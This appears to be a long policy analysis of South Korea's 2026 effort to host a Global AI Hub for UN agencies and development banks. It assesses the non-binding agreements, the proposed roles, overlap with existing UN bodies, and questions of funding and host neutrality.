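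A statute would not have solved the problem of people leaving either. On 6 August, 박 (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, reported that two of the most important AI jobs in the government had long been vacant: the president's senior secretary for AI and the full-time vice-chair of the strategy committee. In June, 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, had expected Lee Ki-hyuk of Amazon Web Services to become senior secretary and the previous secretary, Ha Jung-woo, to become minister for small businesses. Seven weeks later the secretary's post was still empty, and at the end of August Ha went to the strategy committee instead.

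The statutory committee, which has about 50 members and is chaired by the president, had no full-time vice-chair for part of the summer. A statute makes a committee harder to abolish, but the committee's work still depends on having its key posts filled.

### The task force of 2 December

Ha's arrival gave the strategy committee an active leader again, one who wanted more influence abroad. In his inaugural speech on 31 August, he called the committee the country's highest "control tower" for AI policy and promised to settle disputes between ministries. He also wanted South Korea to become a "global AI cooperation platform", according to 안 (2026), in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집*. From the speech, 안 lists projects in chips, robots and other physical AI, data centres and a set of future growth industries, but not the hub, although the "platform" sounds a lot like it. Money Today's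 *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026) likewise describes Ha's goal a week later as making the country irreplaceable in the global AI supply chain.

On 2 December the committee launched a task force for "global AI strategic cooperation", led by Ha. It held its first meeting in the Seoul Square office building. The aim was to start a nationwide system for cooperation with other countries on AI, according to *국가AI위, 글로벌 AI 전략협력 TF 출범…하정우 부위원장 리더 맡아 대외협력 가동* (이, 2026).

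There is no evidence so far that this task force has taken over the hub from the prime minister's committee. Its title is broad enough to cover the hub, and Ha probably knows the subject already, because he was the first head of AI policy in the president's office, where Kim Woo-chang also worked. But his stated priorities suggest that the task force is at least as likely to deal with chips, investment and agreements between governments as with the hub.

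Site selection was meanwhile proceeding separately. On 25 November, the city of Incheon expected the government to invite bids in December and choose a location around February 2027, according to 김 (2026), *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*. The government probably would not have chosen to hand the whole project to a new body days before opening a competition between cities.

An overlap is still likely. The strategy committee has a legal mandate to coordinate ministries on AI, and the president chairs it. If Ha's task force and the prime minister's committee disagreed about what to offer a UN agency, the president would have to decide, because a prime minister's directive cannot override a statute and the prime minister works under the president. UN agencies may also have to ask two South Korean bodies the same question, and the answers could differ.

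## What the hub is meant to do

South Korean negotiators have presented UN agencies with a two-stage plan for the hub, which is the clearest account so far of what the agencies would get from it. According to Asia Business Daily, specialist staff would first build a common AI platform for the UN, and each agency would then use AI in its own programmes.

### The two-stage plan

The argument for a common platform is that the agencies have many of the same needs. Translating reports, reading satellite images and checking software for security flaws are much the same job at the WHO as at the World Food Programme (WFP). An agency's only AI engineer has to do everything alone, and their projects may stop when they leave. Ten engineers in one office could specialise and cover for each other.

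Each agency would still be responsible for using AI in its own programmes, and this is likely to be the harder part. A model that predicts a food shortage does little good if nobody at the WFP has the authority to move food on the basis of a prediction. Only the WFP could change its procedures to allow this, even if the platform's staff built the model.

The order of the stages is open to question, because UN agencies have already started AI projects without a common platform. *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026*, a set of slides by an official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), counts more than 785 AI activities across 55 UN bodies (Scarabino, 2026). South Korea can argue that so many separate efforts show that the UN badly needs a common platform, but a sceptic can reply that the agencies are managing without one. Either way, engineers who design the platform first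 may find that it doesn't suit the existing projects. It would probably be safer to pick two or three of those projects and build only the shared parts they need.

People familiar with the negotiations told Asia Business Daily that senior White House officials, the UN Secretary-General and the Swiss president had all called the plan innovative. Their praise is weak evidence that the plan is good, since people in those positions seldom criticize a visiting delegation's idea when they meet.

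### What the agencies could share

"Shared infrastructure" could mean computing power, data, models or staff. South Korea has been much clearer about wanting to share these resources than about how much it will provide.

| Resource | What South Korea has offered so far |
|---|---|
| Computing power | A general promise of shared infrastructure, with no public figure for chips, hours or money |
| Data | Help for organisations and countries that want to share data, with no list of data sets |
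| Models | Sharing of existing models and development of new ones, with no model named |
| Staff | Talks on how many people the UN would send and what share would be Korean, with no announced result |

Agencies would need computing power to adapt models to new tasks and to run the finished models. Adapting a model takes many chips for a few days or weeks. Running it takes fewer chips at a time, but the bills continue for as long as people use it. Agencies can already rent this computing power from commercial cloud companies, so a South Korean offer would matter mainly if it were cheaper or if an agency didn't want its data on those companies' servers.

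An official from Cha Ji-ho's office told Asia Business Daily that South Korea had gained recognition as a place to share data safely without depending on the United States or China. "Less dependent" would be fairer, because South Korean data centres rely heavily on AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Breeze in Busan also points out that the country is a US treaty ally with close ties to the American technology economy.

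Computing power is also a poor reason to build a campus, because an engineer in Nairobi can use a data centre in South Korea over the internet. The two-stage plan would work technically even if the staff stayed where they are, so the case for bringing people together has to rest on what they would learn from each other.

Data may be the most valuable thing the agencies have, but it is also the hardest to share. The UN refugee agency holds records on people who could be in danger if their government found them. Countries report disease outbreaks to the WHO for public health purposes and may object if another organisation uses the figures in its model. A single pool of UN data is therefore unlikely. The agencies could more easily share weather records, road maps, crop prices and satellite images. For sensitive records, each agency could train a copy of a model on its own computers and share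 only the changes to the model. The records would stay with the agency, though an attacker can sometimes recover parts of the training data from a model.

The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that poorer countries risk lasting dependence on outside AI, including systems trained on their own national data. The hub could easily produce such a system. If agencies collected health data in Malawi, adapted a model in South Korea and then had a South Korean company sell it to Malawi's health ministry, the ministry would have a useful tool but little control over it. An agreement that let Malawi keep, inspect and modify the model would help, as would training Malawian engineers to do so.

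Models are easy to copy, but people have to test them, update them and take responsibility for their errors. This makes staff the scarcest of the four resources, so the unfinished talks on staffing will strongly affect what the platform can deliver.

### The three roles announced in May

According to Digital Today, the May 2026 declaration gave the hub three roles. First, it would help developing countries adopt AI through policy and standards, and would write technical standards and guidelines. Second, it would arrange cooperation among organisations and countries, including the sharing of data, models and examples of AI in use. Third, its staff would develop tools and models and test them in practice.

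Guidelines could help with quite basic decisions. A health ministry that wants to buy software for reading X-rays has to decide how to test it, what the seller may do with patients' images and who is responsible for a missed tumour. Many ministries have nobody who has done this before. The WHO and the ITU could write a common set of tests and contract terms for them to start from.

Sharing examples sounds even more modest, but it could save a lot of money if the agencies included their failures. Organisations that depend on donations have a reason to publicise successful pilots and keep quiet about failed ones, and a hub that collected only success stories would mainly provide publicity.

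Most of the roles fit the two-stage plan. Sharing data and models is work for a common platform, and trying out tools is how an agency would begin to use AI in its programmes. The newspaper's account of the two stages does not mention standards, but they were not new in May. Digital Watch's *South Korea seeks support for global AI hub*, on the March talks with Switzerland, describes a programme to promote collaboration on AI rules, education and innovation.

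By November the plan included a physical campus. 김 describes it as a place where staff of international organisations would be permanently present, run joint projects and field tests, and discuss the related policies and standards.

### The development banks' hub

As finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol wanted the development banks to gather their own AI centres in a second hub in South Korea and help pay for wider use of tools that UN bodies had tested. Pilot projects often lack the money to expand. An agency might use a grant to test a tool in, say, 20 clinics and publish good results, but then the grant ends. Reaching 2,000 clinics takes far more money, usually from the country's government. A development bank can lend that government the money, but its staff first have to judge whether the project is sound. A well-documented test by the WHO would make that judgement easier.

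This would work better for some problems than for others. Governments borrow for hospitals, farming and job training because their own citizens benefit and the economy may grow enough for them to repay the loan. They are much less willing to borrow to help refugees from a neighbouring country, so the refugee agency and the IOM would still depend mostly on donors.

The World Bank's centre is the only part of the banks' hub already operating. World Bank (2025) announced the launch on 1 December 2025 and said the centre would work on digital and data infrastructure, public services, and a digital economy that includes women and young people. Its office is in Songdo, according to a World Bank brochure. South Korea's finance ministry, 기획재정부 (2025), called it the bank's only digital think tank and an incubator for all the bank's digital and AI projects. The centre does early research, gives technical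 and policy advice, and trains officials. It could help a government prepare a project, but it is not a computing centre that UN agencies could use.

*Small AI to Big AI* (Choi, 2026), a set of slides by a senior economist at the World Bank, contrasts the bank's emphasis on "Small AI" with South Korea's policy, which centres on "Big AI". Small AI generally means cheap applications that do a specific job and can run on an ordinary phone, often with a poor connection. Big AI means large models and the data centres behind them. Choi argues that poorer countries can still learn from South Korea, and the centre's job is to adapt those lessons for them.

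This difference affects what the hub should buy. The World Bank reports that nearly a third of the world's people are offline and that fewer than 1% of people in low-income countries use generative AI tools. A large cluster of chips in South Korea would do little to help a nurse without a reliable internet connection, unless engineers used it to make a model small enough to run on her phone.

South Korea has since signed AI agreements with other development banks. On 3 May 2026, Koo signed a memorandum with the Asian Development Bank for a Center for AI Innovation and Development in South Korea and asked the bank to take part in the Global AI Hub, according to Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol Signs MOU with ADB to Establish AI Innovation Center* (2026). On 9 September, he signed a letter of intent with the African Development Bank for a Korea-Africa AI hub, which the two sides expect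 to base in South Korea. allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026) reports that public and private institutions in South Korea will fund the hub and that the partners will review progress over two years.

By 20 October the new finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, was referring to six development banks (The Korea Herald, *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'*, 2026). Five had joined the May declaration, and the African Development Bank is probably the sixth. According to 오's *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정...한국 들어설 AI센터 운영 지원* (2026), the government signed an agreement on 11 November to pay into a trust fund at the Asian Development Bank. A trust fund is money that a donor gives a bank to spend on an agreed purpose, in this case running the planned centre and supporting AI projects in developing countries.

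The banks' hub, which has an open office and a funding agreement, is therefore further along than the UN agencies' hub it was supposed to complement. This is not very surprising, because a finance ministry regularly deals with development banks and each bank can set up its own centre without waiting for the others. But if the UN hub is delayed, South Korea may end up with bank offices that have money for AI projects but few tested UN tools to spend it on.

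### An example: crop disease

DeepLeaf, a Moroccan start-up that uses AI to monitor crop health, offers an existing example of how the parts might fit together. It opened its foundation model, a general model that others can adapt, so that founders elsewhere in Africa could build tools for their own crops and countries. *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026), from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), presents this as an example of the work of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, which UNDP leads with Italy's industry ministry. UNDP says the shared model now reaches millions of farmers, but gives no figures on how often the advice is right or whether harvests have improved.

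The South Korean hub has no part in this project. As a hypothetical example, a company in Ghana might want to adapt the model to detect cassava mosaic, a viral disease that discolours the leaves and shrinks the harvest.

The company would first need data. Farmers and agricultural advisers in Ghana would photograph leaves, and local plant scientists would label the pictures as healthy or diseased. Ghana's government would set the terms for using the pictures. The WFP could add data on food prices and transport routes to show where a failed harvest would do the most harm. The hub's staff would help the parties agree on a common format and on who may reuse the data.

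The hub would then lend computing power, and its engineers would help the company adapt DeepLeaf's model. With tens of thousands of photographs, this is a fairly small job. The engineers would test the adapted model on pictures from districts they had left out of the training data, because a model that does well on familiar fields can do badly on new ones. They would also shrink the model to run on a cheap phone.

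The field test would have to take place in Ghana over at least one growing season. Some villages would get the tool and others would wait, so researchers could compare harvests. A grant from the hub or a bank's trust fund could pay for the test. If the tool worked, Ghana's government could ask the African Development Bank for a loan to expand it. Most of the loan would probably pay for advisers and healthy cassava cuttings, since a correct diagnosis is little use to a farmer who has nothing else to plant.

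In this example, the model comes from Morocco, the data and the test from Ghana, and the loan from a bank in Ivory Coast. The hub contributes engineers, computing power and introductions. A small company would struggle to arrange these alone, but they are a fairly small part of the whole. Awkwardly, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN agency that knows most about crop disease, was not among the nine organisations in the May declaration. It is based in Rome, where its innovation office took part in UNDP's event.

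### Would the hub duplicate existing work?

The Rome hub already does much of what the example requires. UNDP reports that the hub has money set aside to invest alongside partners in Africa and a "Compute Accelerator" programme for African innovators. One participant, the Tunisian company NextAV, uses AI to sharpen public satellite images, and the Italian grid operator Terna is testing NextAV's work for planning and monitoring infrastructure. The Rome hub began in 2025 with the backing of the G7 group of rich democracies, so it has a head start on the South Korean one.

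The Rome hub concentrates on Africa and on partnerships with companies, while the South Korean hub would involve more UN agencies and more regions. UNDP supports both, and presumably does not regard them as interchangeable. But South Korea is also planning its separate Korea-Africa hub, so an African start-up could soon have three similar-sounding places to apply to for help. When the governor of South Chungcheong, a South Korean province, visited Rome in August 2026, he expressed interest in a formal partnership, which seems better than competing.

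The most serious objection to the platform in the two-stage plan is probably its overlap in computing with the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC). This Geneva organisation has provided shared computing to UN bodies since the 1970s and now offers cloud services, cybersecurity and AI. If agencies want a common technical platform, expanding the one they already use may be cheapest. South Korea could pay for that, or supply computing power through UNICC. UNICC was not among the organisations in the May declaration, and South Korean officials have not publicly explained how the hub would relate to it.

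The ITU's AI for Good network is strongest in meetings, contacts and information. Its portal, the UN AI Resource Hub, gives access to AI activities and expertise across the UN, and its competition has selected more than 200 start-ups to present their ideas, according to Scarabino. ITEdgeNews' *AI beckons to everyone everywhere* (2026) reports that the network's July 2026 summit was part of a digital week in Geneva that drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. A South Korean hub that held conferences and collected examples would mostly duplicate this work.

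The ITU does not seem to feel threatened by the hub, though it may have the most to lose from duplication. It signed the March letter, and at the May event its secretary-general called initiatives like the hub "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere", according to ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026). But the endorsement required nothing of the ITU and does not show whether it would move staff to South Korea.

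Two newer UN bodies overlap with the hub much less, because neither exists to build software for places such as refugee camps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments, companies and researchers a place to discuss policy. ITU describes the Dialogue as the first such platform with a General Assembly mandate.

South Korea nevertheless has a prominent role in the Dialogue. In October 2026, the president of the General Assembly named South Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, as co-chair with Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). They are preparing the session of 3–4 May 2027 in New York. About 100 people attended the first consultation, 이데일리's *韓 주재 유엔 'AI 글로벌 대화' 준비 시동…첫 협의에 100여명 참석* (2026)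 reports. The post gives South Korean diplomats useful contacts for the hub, but a co-chair who used it to promote his own country's project would annoy the other members.

The best reply to the charge of duplication is that South Korea is offering a place for applied work and leaving the rules to Geneva and New York. Breeze in Busan argues that the UN already has places for scientific and diplomatic work on AI, while the place for training, demonstration projects and joint applied work is less settled. It points to the agencies that signed in March. The ILO has expertise in jobs and retraining, the WHO in health systems, the WFP in food delivery, and the IOM in migration. These agencies seem better suited to practical projects than to writing a treaty.

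This reply is convincing for the tools and field tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the hub's role in standards. The May declaration includes writing technical standards, and Cha Ji-ho talks of designing global ones. Three organisations already develop international standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission and the ITU. In Seoul in December 2025, they issued a joint statement on AI standards, as ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) records. They work by consensus among many countries and experts, and a campus in South Korea would have no obvious authority to bypass them.

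The two positions are compatible if "standards" means something modest. The hub's staff could do applied work, such as writing a common format for disease data or a checklist for testing medical software, and the ITU could take the useful parts into its formal process. If South Korean officials mean rules that other countries and companies have to follow, the hub would compete with Geneva, and they should stop saying it won't.

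The applied-work defence has another problem. Park describes attracting the AI functions of UN bodies as the core of the project, and Kim Woo-chang's original proposal was to gather these functions in South Korea. Moving an existing team from Geneva would not duplicate anything, but Geneva would lose the jobs. Creating a new team would avoid a fight over jobs but make duplication more likely. The government will have to choose between moving and creating teams for each agency, but so far it has talked as if it could have the advantages of both.

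### What South Korea expects to gain

Cha Ji-ho told Asia Business Daily that South Korea would lead the use of AI in services such as health care and education. The country is better known for exporting chips, cars and ships. A South Korean company that had tested its software with the WHO in several countries would find it easier to sell to health ministries elsewhere.

Kim Dong-hwan, head of the South Korean AI company 42Maru, is more specific in 전자신문's *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026). He wants the government to ensure that domestic companies and research institutes can carry out the hub's public projects, pilots and joint research. He also wants a separate route to help them enter the international public market. He warns that without links to domestic industry, the hub will probably remain a diplomatic symbol. Kim is not a neutral judge, since his company might benefit,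 but his worry is reasonable because many international centres do little beyond holding a couple of conferences a year.

His remedy could conflict with the UN's purchasing rules. UN agencies normally buy through open international competition, and they could not reserve contracts for South Korean companies just because South Korea provides the building. The government could legitimately teach small companies how to bid, pay for translation and certification, or fund pilots itself. It would be much harder to justify companies helping the hub write a technical guideline and then selling agencies the only product that met it.

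Cities competing for the campus also hope to benefit commercially. Incheon's preparations include one group to find places where companies can test AI at its airport and port, and another to help tested products reach local businesses and foreign markets, according to 김. Cargo handling at a large modern port is a good test for some WFP logistics software, but it would be less useful for judging whether the software works at a flooded river crossing in South Sudan, where the agency is more likely to need help.

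The hub has gained political attention faster than it has gained projects. President Lee presented his plans for it to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 (최, 2026, *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안…“글로벌 AI허브 조성*). Kim Dong-hwan argues that the world will judge the hub more by whether it solves real problems than by whether it has powerful models. To solve such problems, the agencies need at least one joint project with a country, a budget and somebody in charge. No such project had appeared in coverage of the hub by the end of November.

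## How South Korea sought the support of UN agencies

In March 2026 South Korea asked the UN agencies for a public expression of interest, and got one within a week of the task force's first meeting. At the time, it had no joint project to show them and no building to offer.

### The trip to New York and Geneva

Kim Min-seok went to the United States first. His trip included a visit to the UN headquarters in New York, according to *PM Discusses AI Hub Cooperation with Swiss President*, a news item on the website of the Turkish think tank ANKASAM. He had planned to see several organisations there, including UNICEF and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP signed the letter of intent a few days later, while UNICEF did not sign anything until May.

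The signing took place in Geneva, where the ILO, the IOM, the ITU and the WHO have their head offices. Before the ceremony, Kim met the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the WHO separately and explained how South Korea proposed to host the hub. All three expressed support and agreed to "communicate closely" on the details, Diplomacy Beyond reports, citing the prime minister's office. This is the South Korean government's account of private meetings, and the agency heads were unlikely to criticise a visiting prime minister's proposal to his face. Their organisations' decision to sign is better evidence of interest than what they said in the meetings.

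Kim attended the ceremony on 17 March, but Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, signed for South Korea. Representatives of the ILO, IOM, ITU, WHO, WFP and UNDP signed for the UN side.

### What the letter commits each side to

The six agencies said they were willing to cooperate on establishing a Global AI Hub in South Korea. Diplomacy Beyond describes the letter as non-binding and says South Korea and the agencies would negotiate the hub's governance, structure and funding later. Press reports on the signing do not quote the letter.

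Under international law, a document's title does not decide whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, because the ministers had recorded commitments in them. A letter in which the parties say they are willing to cooperate, but put off every question about money and control, is far less likely to be binding. If the press descriptions are right, both the WHO and South Korea could withdraw from the project without breaking any obligation.

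According to Breeze in Busan, such a letter does not settle the hub's legal status, its staff's immunities, who works there, who pays, or how much autonomy it has. These are most of the things an agency would want to know before sending staff to South Korea.

In the letter, the agencies expressed interest in a hub "in the country", which gave South Korea some support for the location as well as the shared platform. Any other government that wanted to host the same platform would now have to explain why the agencies should change their minds.

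Breeze in Busan concludes that South Korea gained "leverage". The letter does seem to have provided leverage at home, because it gave the prime minister a reason to demand plans from ministries. The conclusion is less convincing for the UN agencies, which had made no concessions and could still ask for better terms.

The letter's modest content also helps explain why it was agreed so quickly. South Korean officials told Asia Business Daily that negotiators usually need several years just to review the articles of an agreement with the UN, and that this deal took a few months. A senior UN official reportedly told Cha Ji-ho's team that he or she had never seen the UN unite and sign so quickly. But such agreements usually take years because lawyers argue about immunities, taxes and liability, and the parties to this letter had postponed those arguments. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates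 the negotiators' achievement, though getting six organisations with separate heads and boards to sign one text in a few months is still respectable diplomacy.

### The call with the Swiss president

On 18 March, the day after the signing, Kim and Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, spoke by telephone for 20 minutes. Switzerland had an interest in the matter because four of the six signatories employ many people in Geneva.

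ANKASAM, citing the prime minister's office, reports that Kim told Parmelin the hub was an international programme to advance "discussions on technology, rules and education". A week earlier, the same office had presented it as a way to share AI infrastructure and run joint projects. Geneva already hosts discussions about rules, so Kim seems to have described the hub to the Swiss president in the terms most likely to worry him. The summary of the call may have left out the rest of what Kim said.

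Digital Watch described the contact as a meeting held partly to "support the project", a stronger claim than the prime minister's office made. Parmelin reportedly said only that he wanted stronger ties and further talks, without supporting or opposing the project.

### Why the name changed

The new name came into use around the time of the signing. Diplomacy Beyond's article on the letter uses "Global AI Hub" for what the agencies agreed to cooperate on and "UN AI Hub" for what South Korea wanted to launch. By 24 March, the hosting committee was meeting under the new name.

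The government has not publicly given a reason for the name change, so any explanation is a guess. The most likely one is that South Korea had no right to use the old name. In 1946 the General Assembly asked member states to prevent anybody from using the UN's name without the Secretary-General's permission. Six agencies could not give that permission on his behalf, and their lawyers would probably have noticed the problem when they read a draft of the letter.

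The name "UN AI Hub" may also have caused confusion with the ITU's own portal, the UN AI Resource Hub. An ITU official asked to sign a letter using that name could reasonably have suggested another.

The development banks joined publicly in May, two months after the change. Most of them are outside the UN, so "Global" covers them better, but this explains the change only if South Korea was already planning in March to include them.

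Incheon still used the old name in July, when it gathered representatives of 15 international organisations with offices in its Songdo district to discuss attracting the "UN Global AI Hub", according to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives*. The mayor called the hub a UN-affiliated platform. A city has good reason to keep "UN" in the name when it is asking residents to support a bid, but the name implies a closer connection than the agencies have agreed to.

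### The joint statement of 21 May

On 21 May Kim Min-seok and the ministries held a "vision declaration ceremony" at the Grand Hyatt hotel in Seoul. Nine international organisations and five development banks took part and issued a joint statement with the government. All six signatories of the March letter attended, joined by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the refugee agency UNHCR and UNICEF.

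| Organisation | Head office | Letter of intent, 17 March | Joint statement, 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Geneva | Yes | Yes |
| IOM | Geneva | Yes | Yes |
| ITU | Geneva | Yes | Yes |
| WHO | Geneva | Yes | Yes |
| WFP | Rome | Yes | Yes |
| UNDP | New York | Yes | Yes |
| UNEP | Nairobi | No | Yes |
| UNHCR | Geneva | No | Yes |
| UNICEF | New York | No | Yes |
| Five development banks | Various | No | Yes |

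These three additions made the hub's stated aims more believable. South Korea had been talking about climate change and refugees, and the UN's main bodies for both had now joined. UNICEF brought experience of schools and vaccination in poor countries. However, none of the three is reported to have signed the March letter, so the statement is the only reported evidence of their support.

Digital Today names the five banks as the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration. South Korea is a shareholder in all five, so its finance ministry already had staff who dealt with them every week. That made them easier to recruit than the UN agencies.

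The statement gave the hub the three roles of guidance, cooperation and tool development. The government and its partners also promised permanent channels of communication and a phased implementation plan that working groups would draw up. Digital Today's account does not give a deadline for the plan, the number of groups or their leaders' names. The working groups are still the most useful promise in the statement, because they would eventually have to settle specifics such as the number of staff.

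### What the agencies said themselves

Most of the agencies' reported enthusiasm comes from South Korean officials or from speeches at a ceremony South Korea organised. Amy Pope of the IOM, Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU and Alexander De Croo of UNDP all gave congratulatory remarks on 21 May and promised to cooperate, Digital Today reports. (The English version of its article names De Croo's predecessor, Achim Steiner, by mistake.)

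The ITU's own note on the event includes Bogdan-Martin's praise for the hub and her warning that unequal access to AI could widen inequality. The ITU also called the event the "launch of the Global AI Hub", though the hub did not yet have an office, staff or budget.

Houngbo has shown the most sustained interest. On the day of the ceremony, he thanked South Korea for proposing the initiative, and the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, asked him for the ILO's cooperation in running the hub, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era*. The next day, Houngbo met President Lee, who said that AI replacing workers would become a major global issue and asked for advice on labour policy. Houngbo replied that the ILO was "ready to actively participate" in the hub, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*,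 which cites the presidential spokesperson's written briefing.

In May he congratulated Lee on the hub's launch, but in June his wording was more cautious, or at least more exact. Meeting Kim Young-hoon again during the ILO's annual conference in Geneva, he said he hoped cooperation would deepen through South Korea's "push to build" a hub and joint projects with the ILO, according to Herald Business' *Meeting held on sidelines of 114th ILO Conference in Geneva*.

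The minister gave another description of the hub in his own speech to the conference, saying South Korea would establish it with international organisations and development banks "to lead discussions on international labor agendas and cooperation", according to SBS Star's *Labor Minister Kim Younghoon at ILO Conference*. South Korean ministers tend to describe the hub in terms of whatever their audience cares about. This is normal salesmanship and has probably helped to bring in agencies with little in common, but it will cause difficulty later, when the working groups have to fit these descriptions into one budget.

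### Briefing the governments

In July the science, finance and foreign ministries explained the hub to diplomats from more than 60 countries. 이 describes the briefing as the government's way of presenting the plan directly to the international community.

Member states were a harder audience than the agencies' staff. They sit on the governing bodies that approve budgets and large moves of staff, where a government annoyed at learning of the hub from the newspapers could obstruct the plan. South Korea was sensible to brief member states before asking any agency for a binding commitment. Briefing them before the May ceremony would have been better, although a plan backed by nine organisations was presumably easier to present than one backed by six.

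Embassies send people to briefings to find out what is going on, so attendance is weak evidence of support. 이 does not report that any of the governments endorsed the hub.

### Did seven countries compete?

The claim that South Korea beat six other countries, all offering far more money, comes mainly from unnamed South Korean officials quoted in a late May article in Asia Business Daily. Coverage of the hub cites no confirmation from the UN or any of the six governments. The article gives no figure for any of the seven offers, including South Korea's own, which the officials certainly knew even if they did not know exactly what Japan had offered.

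The United States is the least likely bidder of the six. It left the WHO in January 2026, and according to the same article, the UN neglected AI because American funding was suspended. While cutting its payments to UN agencies, the United States would have had to offer some of them what the newspaper called "astronomical" sums to host their AI work. Senior White House officials also reportedly called South Korea's plan innovative.

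On 16 July representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *중국 외교부, 세계인공지능협력기구의 조기 가동을 추진할 것* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster China Radio International. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. China could have wanted a UN hub as well, but South Korean officials may simply have counted the Shanghai plan as a competing bid, since both governments wanted to host an international AI institution.

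The story of a contest among seven countries may have grown out of private offers to individual agencies. An agency head could have improved his or her bargaining position by truthfully telling the South Koreans that another country had also been in touch. If tired negotiators heard six such remarks over several months, each about a different country, they could easily have concluded that South Korea was competing with six others.

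The officials also had a motive to exaggerate, because beating six larger or richer rivals is more impressive than getting others to support their own proposal. It is reasonable to believe that some other countries wanted UN work on AI, but the present evidence does not justify repeating the claim that seven governments bid for this hub.

### Why the agencies might choose South Korea

An official from Cha's office attributed South Korea's success to its technology and financial capacity. Much of this explanation can be checked, which makes it more useful than the officials' account of the competition. South Korea makes advanced memory chips, has its own AI companies, runs many public services online and is rich enough to pay for a campus. Citing financial capacity seems to conflict with the claim that everyone else offered more, though a host can have plenty of money and still not be the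 highest bidder.

South Korea had also prepared a plan for what the agencies could build together and then use separately. Most offers to host an international body consist of a building and a subsidy, and leave the body to decide what to do there. South Korea's plan saved a good deal of effort for organisations with a few overworked AI specialists.

Breeze in Busan also cites the country's record in AI diplomacy. South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, took a leading part in international talks on military AI, and gave its foreign ministry a more explicit role in AI. It had also hosted the Green Climate Fund for more than a decade. The agencies could see from this record that South Korean officials knew the subject and had dealt with international staff, though it does not prove that the country would run a good hub.

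The agencies' shortage of money was probably the strongest reason. In May 2025 the WHO's member states approved a 2026–27 budget that was 21% smaller than originally proposed. An agency in that position cannot easily hire engineers, so it welcomes a government that offers to pay for some of them, even if the government's plan is vague.

The same shortage makes the agencies' support less reliable than it looks. An organisation that is dismissing people in Geneva can sign a letter for free, but it cannot send 20 staff to South Korea unless somebody else pays their salaries. If South Korea pays nearly all the costs, it will be tempted to decide what the staff work on. The agencies, some of which badly need the money, would then have to choose between it and their independence.

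### Does a host have to be neutral?

South Korea is a military ally of the United States, and its chip industry is deeply involved in the American effort to stay ahead of China in AI. Governments on poor terms with the United States might therefore distrust a hub in South Korea, or at least hesitate to send their data there.

Breeze in Busan accepts the premise but disputes the conclusion. In its view, South Korea should stop hinting that it is neutral in the rivalry, because nobody will believe it. An international institution needs a host that is predictable and administratively competent, has clear laws, and does not repeatedly draw the institution's work into its own short-term politics, and a country with allies can meet those requirements.

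The historical record mostly supports this reply. The UN has its headquarters in the United States, and the WFP has its in Italy, a member of NATO. Trouble has come from unpredictable behaviour by the host. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. Delegates objected to New York that year mainly because they could not rely on the host to let people in, rather than because of American alliances in general.

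A similar test for South Korea would be whether a Chinese or Iranian engineer employed by the ITU would get a visa and the same access to the hub's computers as a Canadian colleague. That may depend partly on the US government, whatever South Korea promises, because American export controls cover many advanced AI chips. North Korea is a harder case because it belongs to the WHO and the ITU, but South Korean law restricts contact with its citizens. A North Korean health official could attend a WHO course in Geneva but would find it very difficult to attend one in Incheon.

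These cases would affect a small share of the hub's work, and the agencies could handle some of them by running courses elsewhere. They matter because an organisation with nearly universal membership cannot close one of its offices to a few members. Breeze in Busan recommends broad access to programmes, transparent legal terms and a clear multilateral mandate. A written rule on access would help the hub's reputation more than speeches about neutrality.

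Predictability is also a hard standard for South Korea to meet. President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and the country then had several acting presidents in six months. South Korea's institutions kept working and it hosted the APEC summit on time, so the episode can be seen as a test they passed. A cautious agency lawyer would still ask for guarantees that do not depend on who is president.

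### Has South Korea won?

Asia Business Daily reported in May that South Korea had "succeeded in its bid". The same article reported that the city, staffing and budget were still undecided, although a country that has won the right to host an institution normally knows at least its size.

The two documents do not support the claim either. In March, six agencies said they were willing to cooperate, and in May, nine organisations and five banks endorsed a vision and promised to plan. There is no public record of any agency agreeing to open an office in the hub, transfer a team to it or pay for part of it.

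South Korean commentary after May is more careful. In his column of 7 July, Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru described the country as actively working to attract and create the hub. He treated the banks' interest as improving its chances, according to 전자신문, which suggests that South Korea had not yet secured the hub.

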